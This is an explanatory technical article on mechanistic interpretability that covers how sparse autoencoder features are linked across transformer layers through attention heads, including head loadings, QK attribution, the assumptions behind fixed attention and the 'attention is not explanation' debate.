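# Linking sparse autoencoder features across transformer layers through attention

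## Attention heads and sparse autoencoder features

Linking sparse autoencoder features through attention is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to determine what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a language model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns or text in Korean. Attention carries information from one word to another inside the model. The technique measures how much a feature at one word contributed to a feature in a later layer, often at a later word, and identifies which part of the attention mechanism carried the contribution.

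### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). These models take in a text and give a probability for every possible next word. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies grammatical agreement using test inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like". The next verb has to agree with "athlete", so it should be "does" rather than "do", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

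The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token, so the fragment has six positions. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

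Each layer of the model has an attention layer, made up of several attention heads, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a plain neural network with one hidden row of units). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as additions. For layer $l$ and position $t$,

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

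$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Every term in the second line has the same position label $t$, because the MLP layer works on each position separately. What it computes at "athlete" stays at that position. Only the first line has a term, $x^{(l,1:t)}$, that also includes earlier positions. Later positions are masked because the model has to predict them. Any effect of "athlete" on the residual stream at "like" must therefore come through an attention head. This also holds for model families such as Pythia, which run the attention and MLP layers in parallel instead of one after the other. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "like" into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

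Each layer only adds to the vector at "like", so at any stage that vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers so far. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a later result came from a given earlier part. However, a normalisation step rescales the vector each time a layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues treat this rescaling as a common factor on everything that passes through that step.

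### What one attention head does

At each position $i$, an attention head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. In the original transformer, $x_i$ had 512 numbers and each of these vectors had 64. The head uses the query from the position that receives information, called the query position, and the keys and values from the positions that can supply it, called the key positions.

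For each pair of query position $i$ and key position $j$ the head computes an attention score, which is a dot product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the next step so lopsided that training stalls. The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for one query position into shares that sum to 1:

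$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The share $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. For example, if a head at the query position "like" has scores of 0, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0 for the six words in order, the softmax gives "athlete" a weight of 0.61 and "managers" 0.22, and the other four words split the remaining 0.17. If the score of "managers" rises from 2 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "athlete" falls to 0.44, because a word's attention weight depends on the other words' scores as well as its own. All the weights of one head on one text make up its attention pattern, which for these six words is a triangular table of 21 numbers.

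The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to full length, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query position. The 2017 paper describes this last step as joining the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own block of that matrix and having it add its own output. Each head's contribution is therefore a well-defined quantity, which matters for tracing.

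Their larger observation is that the four matrices do their work in pairs. Leaving the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ aside, the score equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the head could just as well have one combined matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This is the QK circuit, and it settles where the head attends. The output of the head is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

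and $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit, which settles what the head writes when it attends. The attention weight only scales the written vector up or down. The content depends on the key position alone.

The division between the QK and OV circuits causes a flaw in very small models. Elhage and colleagues examined transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, in which a head can learn that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay". If one head makes both continuations more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then writes the same output in either case, making both "mind" and "bay" more likely.

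The division also allows a technique known as fixed attention. Researchers run the model once on a text, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held constant, so that the QK circuits no longer affect the output. In a model without MLP layers, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens, up to the normalisation step. Most calculations of a link between two features start with this technique.

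When nothing in the text matches its query, an attention head often puts most of its weight on a default position, typically the first token. The value vector there is small, so a weight of 0.9 may move almost no information. Elhage and colleagues therefore display attention patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. Position can also affect the attention score directly. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key matrices according to position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the score in these models also reflects positional information that isn't in the residual stream.

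### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

The formulas above specify exactly which vector a head takes from "athlete" and how the head transforms it, but not what the vector means. The vector combines everything the model has computed about the word so far, such as that it is a noun, that it is singular, and that it relates to sport. To say that a head carried the singular number to the verb, we have to split the vector into interpretable parts.

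Neurons, the hidden units of an MLP layer, are an obvious but awkward way to divide up a model, because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition. A model may represent many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works because only a few features are present at any one time.

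Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find another cause of mixed neurons. They trained models in which superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still mixed. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is about 0.7. Training favours lower loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

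The case against neurons has since weakened. Marks and colleagues had reported that fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms explained most of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. On the same benchmark, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the behaviour. Part of the gap may be due to different definitions, since Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues counted only MLP units. Cammarata has also proposed that much polysemanticity is only apparent and arises as a neuron generalises across related patterns. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites this proposal as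 a reason to study neurons directly.

Interpretable neurons would solve only part of the problem for attention, though, because heads read from the residual stream, which has no neurons. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted the surrounding matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. We need another way to decompose the residual stream vector.

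### How a sparse autoencoder divides a vector

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately, on vectors recorded from a finished model. It rewrites each vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The $d_i$ are unit vectors in the same space as $x$, and together they form the dictionary. A feature is one entry of the dictionary. Its activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present at this token. At any given token, nearly all activations are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the features fail to reconstruct. For example, the vector at "athlete" might be the sum of the bias, 4 times a "singular noun" direction, 2.5 times a "sport" direction, a few dozen smaller feature terms, and an error.

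Two formulas produce this. An encoder computes the activations and a decoder puts the vector back together:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the bias $b$. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative. In early SAEs it set negative numbers to zero; a common later choice, JumpReLU, also zeroes every number below a threshold learned for each feature. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on either the sum of the activations or the number of nonzero activations. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features and a larger error term. These formulas have hardly changed since 2023, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses nearly the same ones.

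McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, aiming for 10 to 150 features to be active on a typical token. These features are learned, so a person or another model tries to work out what each one means by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind for 50 random SAE features from a model with 410 million parameters. They found a clear pattern in 38, a possible one in 8 and none in 4, although 16 of the clear ones seemed to respond to just one particular token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model itself may use. Most other papers call both "features", which obscures the open question of whether they are the same.

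Researchers usually attach SAEs at three places in a layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues attach their attention SAE just before the output matrix, where the heads' outputs are still concatenated, so each segment of a feature's direction corresponds to one known head. An SAE on the residual stream covers everything that later layers can read. However, Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the model's real vectors with SAE reconstructions worsened its predictions more in the residual stream than at the other two places. They suspect that this is because a single layer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is small relative to the whole.

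Error terms therefore matter to the model's behaviour. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, they made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and removing the residual-stream errors from the traced circuits badly disrupted the model. Any contribution an error term makes to a later feature is unlabelled.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output using sparse features. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a vector at one point in the model.

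### From two active features to a link

For subject-verb agreement, as in the athlete example, Marks and colleagues found three kinds of features in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the clause after it, and some promote one form of the verb. Information about the subject's number must somehow move from the subject's position to the end of the clause. Their map of 86 features and error terms accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task, so it describes the mechanism only partly.

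Suppose a "singular noun" feature is active at "athlete" in an early layer, and a "singular verb comes next" feature is active at "like" some layers later. The question is whether the earlier feature helped cause the later one, and through which head. The two may be active together without being connected, since another word or an unlabelled error term could have activated the later feature. If the earlier feature did play a part, an attention head, or a chain of them, must have carried its information across four positions, and the QK circuit of each head involved must have had something to match on.

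## How a link through attention is computed and what it assumes

In the athlete sentence, the source feature, "singular noun", is active at "athlete", and the target feature, "singular verb comes next", is active at "like" one layer later. Each feature belongs to an SAE trained on the residual stream at that feature's layer. The link between them is the part of the target that traces back to the source, and the head loading is the part of the link that one attention head carries.

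### The contribution of one head

The SAE writes the vector at "athlete" as a sum of terms, and the source feature's term is its activation times its direction, $a_s d_s$. With the attention pattern fixed, head $h$ multiplies the whole vector by its OV matrix and by the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ from "like" (position $i$) to "athlete" (position $j$). Both operations are linear, so they act on each term separately. The source's share of what the head writes at "like" is therefore $A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, a_s d_s$. A dot product with the target's own term, $a_t d_t$, then measures how far this share points in the target's direction. The result is the formula that Kamath and colleagues use for head loadings:

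$$c_h = a_s \, a_t \, A^h_{ij} \, \left(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\right)$$

The last factor, the OV coupling, depends only on the weights of the model and the SAEs, so it is the same for every text. A negative coupling means the head pushes the stream away from the target's direction. The other three factors depend on the text. The target activation $a_t$ is the same for every source linked to that target on a given text, so it doesn't affect which source ranks first, but it makes links into strongly active targets larger.

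Adding up $c_h$ over all heads in the layer gives the attention part of the link. The residual connection and the MLP layer contribute the other two parts. The residual connection carries the source forward unchanged at its own position, so it contributes $a_s a_t\,(d_t \cdot d_s)$ when both features are at the same position and nothing otherwise. The MLP layer is nonlinear, so its part has no fixed coefficient, and researchers approximate it with a gradient, the rate at which the target changes when the source changes slightly. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this gradient varies from text to text, so a link through an MLP layer on one text reveals little about the same link on another. For "athlete" and "like" the residual part is zero, but the MLP part may not be, because the MLP layer at "like" can transform what a head has just brought there, and the head formula omits that route.

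Transcoders get round the difficulty with the MLP layer, and they also change the target direction. A link into a transcoder feature uses the feature's encoder vector $e_t$, which determines how strongly it responds to the stream:

$$c_h = a_s \, A^h_{ij} \, \left(e_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\right)$$

With the target activation removed, the link's value is the amount that the source adds, through this head, to the target's pre-activation, which the transcoder compares with the feature's threshold. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows that once attention and normalisation are fixed, all the links into a feature add up to its pre-activation, provided that token embeddings and error terms also count as sources. When the two features are several layers apart, a sum over chains of heads replaces the single OV matrix.

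Dunefsky and colleagues also replace $a_s d_s$ with the whole vector at the key position to measure how much one word contributed through one head. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same expression to help label features automatically. Both papers call the first factor an attention score, but it must be the weight after the softmax, since that is what scales the head's output.

The target direction for a transcoder feature comes from the encoder, because a transcoder replaces an MLP layer and its encoder is part of the substitute model. An SAE doesn't replace any part of the model, so Kamath and colleagues treat its encoder as a tool for estimating activations and take the target direction from the decoder. This choice affects the computed link strengths because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder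 Feature Do?*, measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones, which correspond to angles of about 37 and 57 degrees. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values. A head can therefore write a vector that raises a feature's activation without pointing along its decoder direction, or one that points along the decoder direction without raising the activation.

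### Three heads compared

Suppose the product of the two activations is 3, and the layer has three heads with the following weights and couplings.

| Head | Attention weight | OV coupling | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.054 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.18 |

The weights belong to different heads, so they don't have to sum to 1. Head A attends to "athlete" far more than the other heads but carries the least. Head B carries nearly three times as much as Head A with a ninth of the attention weight. Head A may be moving other information about the word, such as its connection with sport.

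The total is only 0.024 because two heads make sizable contributions with opposite signs, which largely cancel. Without head C, the link would be 0.204. A researcher who keeps only the largest links would discard this one, so it is worth storing each head's contribution separately.

A similar gap between weight and effect appeared in a transformer trained on number theory, where each input position stands for a whole number. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with activation patching, which replaces the internal activity at one position with activity from another input and measures the change in the output. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Position 31 had the largest patching effect, despite a weight below 0.01 in the head listed for comparison, and position 11 was not among the top ten by patching effect. Attention weights were still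 correct indicators that prime-numbered positions are important in general. Patching measures a position's total effect through all routes, so the result can't show whether a large OV coupling explains position 31's effect.

### Why the head attended

The link formula takes the attention weight as given. To explain the weight, we can apply the same decomposition to the attention score. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. The SAE gives each of the two vectors as a bias, a sum of features and an error:

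$$x_i = b + \sum_m a_m d_m + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_n a_n d_n + \varepsilon_j$$

Multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m a_n \left(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\right) + \sum_m a_m\, d_m^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_n a_n\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_n + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + (\text{terms with } \varepsilon)$$

The first sum runs over every pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. This breakdown is called the QK attribution, and its terms add up exactly to the score. For instance, if a "verb due soon" feature at "like" has activation 2, a "singular noun" feature at "athlete" has activation 4, and their coupling through $W_{QK}$ is 0.3, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. Halving either activation halves that amount. The third sum pairs the query-side bias with each key-side feature. It doesn't depend on the query word, so it describes the head's general tendency to attend to certain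 kinds of word.

With 50 active features at each position, a single head has 2,500 feature-pair terms for one pair of words. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and read the largest.

The features that make a head attend to a token are not necessarily the ones the head carries. A head might attend to "athlete" because of a feature for grammatical subjects, and then move the information that the word is singular. The QK attribution and the head loading use different matrices, and describing what happened requires both.

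A complete account of a position's score is not enough to determine its attention weight, because the softmax also depends on the scores of the other positions. If three key positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.67. Raising the second score to 3 reduces that weight to 0.26, although every term in the first position's QK attribution is unchanged.

Adding the same amount to all three scores, however, doesn't change the attention weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Liu and Deng found that the feature-pair scores in Llama-3.1-8B were on average negative at almost every layer, while those in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B were strongly positive. The negative averages don't mean that Llama's heads attend less overall. A term that is equal at every key position also has no effect on the weights. In a model without position encoding or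 normalisation, this would apply to every term that contains the key-side bias.

The expansion does fully explain one quantity, the ratio between two weights. The softmax formula gives

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

so subtracting one word's QK attribution from another's shows which feature pairs made the head prefer the first word to the second. The comparison requires someone to choose the rival word. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions at every key position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the suppressed positions that mattered.

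### Fixed attention

When a source feature grows slightly, a head's output changes for two reasons. The head carries a larger vector, and its attention weights shift:

$$\Delta h_i \approx \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \Delta x_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The link formula keeps the first sum and drops the second. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that, with attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effects between features are exact but omit any influence on the attention patterns. The size of the omission depends on how the head divides its attention. A small change in one score changes the corresponding attention weight $A$ by $A(1-A)$ times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99, so the omission can be larger when a head splits its attention between two words.

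Ameisen and colleagues encountered the problem when they had an 18-layer research model complete a made-up acronym. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model wrote "DAG". Their attribution graph showed clear links from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affected where the heads attended. They also report that their graphs were essentially useless on many other prompts because attention was the central part of the computation.

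Liu and Deng found direct evidence that features can change attention. They used the weights to pick features that should strongly affect a particular head in the next layer, then removed them one at a time while running the models on real texts. The median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times that from removing a comparable feature on the query side, and 9 to 37 times on the key side, depending on the model and layer. These ratios don't describe a typical feature because the features were chosen for their expected effect. Still, a link calculated with fixed attention would miss all of these changes in attention.

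Ameisen and colleagues tested their links by steering features while holding attention at its original values. The calculation also holds attention fixed, so the experiment can't reveal what that assumption misses. They note that a direct link is nearly certain to pass, because the experiment measures the same linear effect again. The experiment is a real test only of whether the predicted indirect effects appear further downstream.

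### Normalisation and position

The normalisation step before each attention layer divides the vector by a measure of its size, and the link calculation treats this divisor as a constant. Suppose a vector consists of a feature of size 3 and, at right angles to it, everything else with size 4. Its length is 5, so after normalisation the two parts are 0.6 and 0.8. If the feature doubles to 6 with the divisor fixed at 5, the parts would become 1.2 and 0.8. But the true length is now 7.2, so the feature grows much less than predicted, to 0.83, and everything else shrinks to 0.55. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed divisors are why their linear model was much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction.

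Calculations that use only the weights have no text from which to take the divisor, so Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction on its own. They compared the resulting attention scores with unnormalised ones in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation at each layer was between 0.88 and 0.985, so the choice barely affects which features rank highest. However, this comparison is between two approximations, neither of which uses the divisor that the model applies on a real text.

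Rotary position embeddings complicate only the attention score. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$, where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two words. A pair of features therefore has a different coupling at each distance. In a simplified two-dimensional case where each step rotates the vectors by 30 degrees, the coupling of a perfectly matched pair falls from 1 at distance zero to 0.87 at one word and 0 at three. Real models combine many such rotations at different speeds. The pair scores that Liu and Deng define contain no rotation, which is equivalent to assuming a distance of zero. The OV circuit has no rotation either, so a head loading is unaffected once we have recorded the actual attention weight.

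Some models also add learned biases to the queries and keys, separate from the SAE's bias. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to keep one fixed QK matrix for each head by moving the biases and rotations into the token vectors. The method requires inverting the query and key projections in a numerically stable way, which was possible in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. It simplifies the calculation, but the score still depends on the distance between tokens.

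### Error terms

An error term can be the source of a link but not the target, so tracing backwards stops when it reaches one. The expansion of the attention score includes errors from both the query and key positions. If features account for 90 per cent of what a head reads at each position, feature pairs cover only about 81 per cent of the score.

In the worst case that Ameisen and colleagues show, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware that was typed with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They use two measures for ordinary prompts. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from input to output entirely through features, and the completeness score also gives partial credit for paths that include some error. On an example prompt, transcoders trained separately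 for each layer scored 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for completeness. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, scored 0.61 and 0.80.

These scores depend partly on how many features are active, because more features provide more labelled paths. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of cross-layer transcoder. The one that reconstructed the model's activity worst still came second on the replacement score, because it used 452 features per token while those with a fixed budget used 360. At an equal budget, letting the number of active features vary between layers improved the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

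Dividing credit among overlapping components is also difficult. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query into a part for the order of items, a part for the words themselves and a remainder, and calculates how much of the attention score each part explains. If the order and word parts overlap, whichever one the researcher removes first gets credit for the shared portion.

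### Whether features are real units

The link formula returns a number for any two directions, so a large value isn't evidence that the model uses either feature as a unit. To test an apparently simple concept, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all twelve. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features. A single connection in the model may therefore appear as many weak links between fragments, and researchers often group similar features by hand to recover it.

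*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a different doubt, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, those features do correspond to units of the model, but training a dictionary took a lot of compute to find them. The paper also distinguishes reconstruction, which measures how well a transcoder copies the output of the MLP layer, from replacement, which measures how well the whole model still predicts text with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Replacement is the stricter test of an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues made that substitution in their 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of varied prompts. For a single prompt, they add the errors back in so that the output matches exactly, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee that the substituted model uses the same mechanism as the original.

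### Larger changes

A link describes the model near its state on one text, and this description can fail abruptly because features have thresholds. Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.2, of which the source contributes 0.3. Removing the source lowers the pre-activation to 0.9, below the threshold, so the target's activation falls from 1.2 to 0, whereas the link predicted a drop of 0.3. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generation, states that the interactions are linear only while the same set of features stays active.

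To test their links, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn across 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted, including indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. In a separate test, they made the same change in the linear model and in the real one, again with attention fixed in both. The results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancy grew with each further layer. To change the model's output, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero had too little effect. The links therefore show reasonably well which features affect which others, but give poor estimates of the size of an effect several layers later.

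### Cheaper links

A simpler score, $a_s a_t A^h_{ij}$, multiplies the attention weight by the activations of the two features. This is the link formula with every OV coupling set to 1. For the three heads above it gives 2.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so head A comes first and head C's negative contribution looks positive. The score is useful for choosing heads to examine because it shows where a head could have carried something, but it doesn't show what the head carried.

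Co-activation is more useful as a filter on real couplings. Features that are never active together can still have a large coupling by accident, since millions of directions share the same space. Ameisen and colleagues found many such couplings in the 18-layer model, even among the largest. For features at the same position, they multiplied each direct coupling by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together, and the top connections became much easier to interpret. But the filter also removes links in which one feature reliably suppresses another, because the two are rarely active at the same time.

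Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared feature activations instead of using couplings. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and compared every pair of features in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. Some features persist almost unchanged, such as one for "panic" that they followed through the first six layers. Others look like logical combinations of earlier features. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are also active, one for Baltic places and one for place names. Removing an earlier feature tended to affect a later one more when the two were more strongly correlated, but the relationship was weak. One reason may be redundancy, since removing one of two features that both activate a third has little visible effect.

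Correlation can give a rough picture of how features develop across a whole model, on all kinds of text at once. But it compares activations at the same token, so it would not directly detect a link through attention between features active at different words, such as a "singular noun" feature at "athlete" and a verb feature at "like".

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match features by comparing their decoder directions, without using any text. For a feature in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, they find the most similar decoder direction in each of the residual stream one layer earlier, the MLP output and the attention output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature was passed on, while one only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. The similarity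 to the direction in the earlier stream is $d_t \cdot d_s$, the coefficient of the residual part of a link.

Laptev and colleagues tested the matches on real texts by removing the matched feature and checking whether the later one switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest, so similarity is some evidence of a causal link. But a match in the attention output doesn't identify the head, the word the information came from or the feature that supplied it. Few features appeared to come from attention. The way they trained their attention SAEs could have caused this, but they saw a somewhat similar pattern in another team's SAEs for Llama and concluded that the two models share the property. Comparing decoder directions also leaves out the head's OV matrix, which can convert one direction into a dissimilar one,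 as when a head turns "singular noun" into "singular verb comes next".

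## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Researchers used attention weights to explain language models for years before they had sparse autoencoders. They usually presented the weights as a heatmap, with the input text shaded more darkly where words received more attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the most heavily shaded words were responsible for the output and concluded that they mostly weren't.

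Most of the models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text once in each direction and produce a vector, the hidden state, at every word. None were transformers. A single attention layer gives each word a weight and passes the weighted sum of the hidden states to a final layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news stories and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

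### Two tests of a heatmap

If a heatmap shows which words mattered, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word's input, and with the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In the BiLSTMs, the average τ ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

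The likely cause is that a BiLSTM's hidden state at "waste" can contain information from the whole review, so a high weight there isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself. When a simpler model's encoder processed each word separately, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

The gradients in this test are computed with attention held fixed, as in the link formula. Deletion gave similar results even though it allows the attention weights to change, so holding attention fixed doesn't explain the weak agreement.

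If a heatmap explains a prediction, very different weights should change that prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many cases where the output barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was effectively the same.

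Suppose a linear final layer would give three hidden states scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 individually. Any attention-weighted average of the three then scores between 1.9 and 2.1. Changing the attention weights can't change the score much when the hidden states are nearly interchangeable.

Positive diabetes cases were an exception because a few words in those summaries are almost conclusive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients aren't a ground truth, that irrelevant words may add noise to τ, and that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found.

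### Four tests in reply

That last point was central to Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative weights, which changed the weights for one text at a time, independently of the layer that computes them. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier combines their weights into a single number, so it's unsurprising that many combinations give about the same prediction. A proper counterexample would be a whole trained model that makes the same predictions with different attention. They ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers.

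One was a baseline with equal weights on every word. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones. On one of the two news-topic tasks, the scores were 0.960 and 0.964 respectively. Attention contributes almost nothing there, so altering it can't show whether it explains anything, and the researchers dropped both news datasets.

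They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies with the seed alone. Attention was surprisingly stable for single sentences from film reviews, but it varied a lot for negative diabetes cases, which makes the large divergences from the earlier search less impressive.

In the most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a small network that processes each word without its neighbours. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help such a network. The table gives the network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

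| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The small network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network predicted better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Trained attention therefore picks out informative words. But the small network made these predictions, so they don't establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words.

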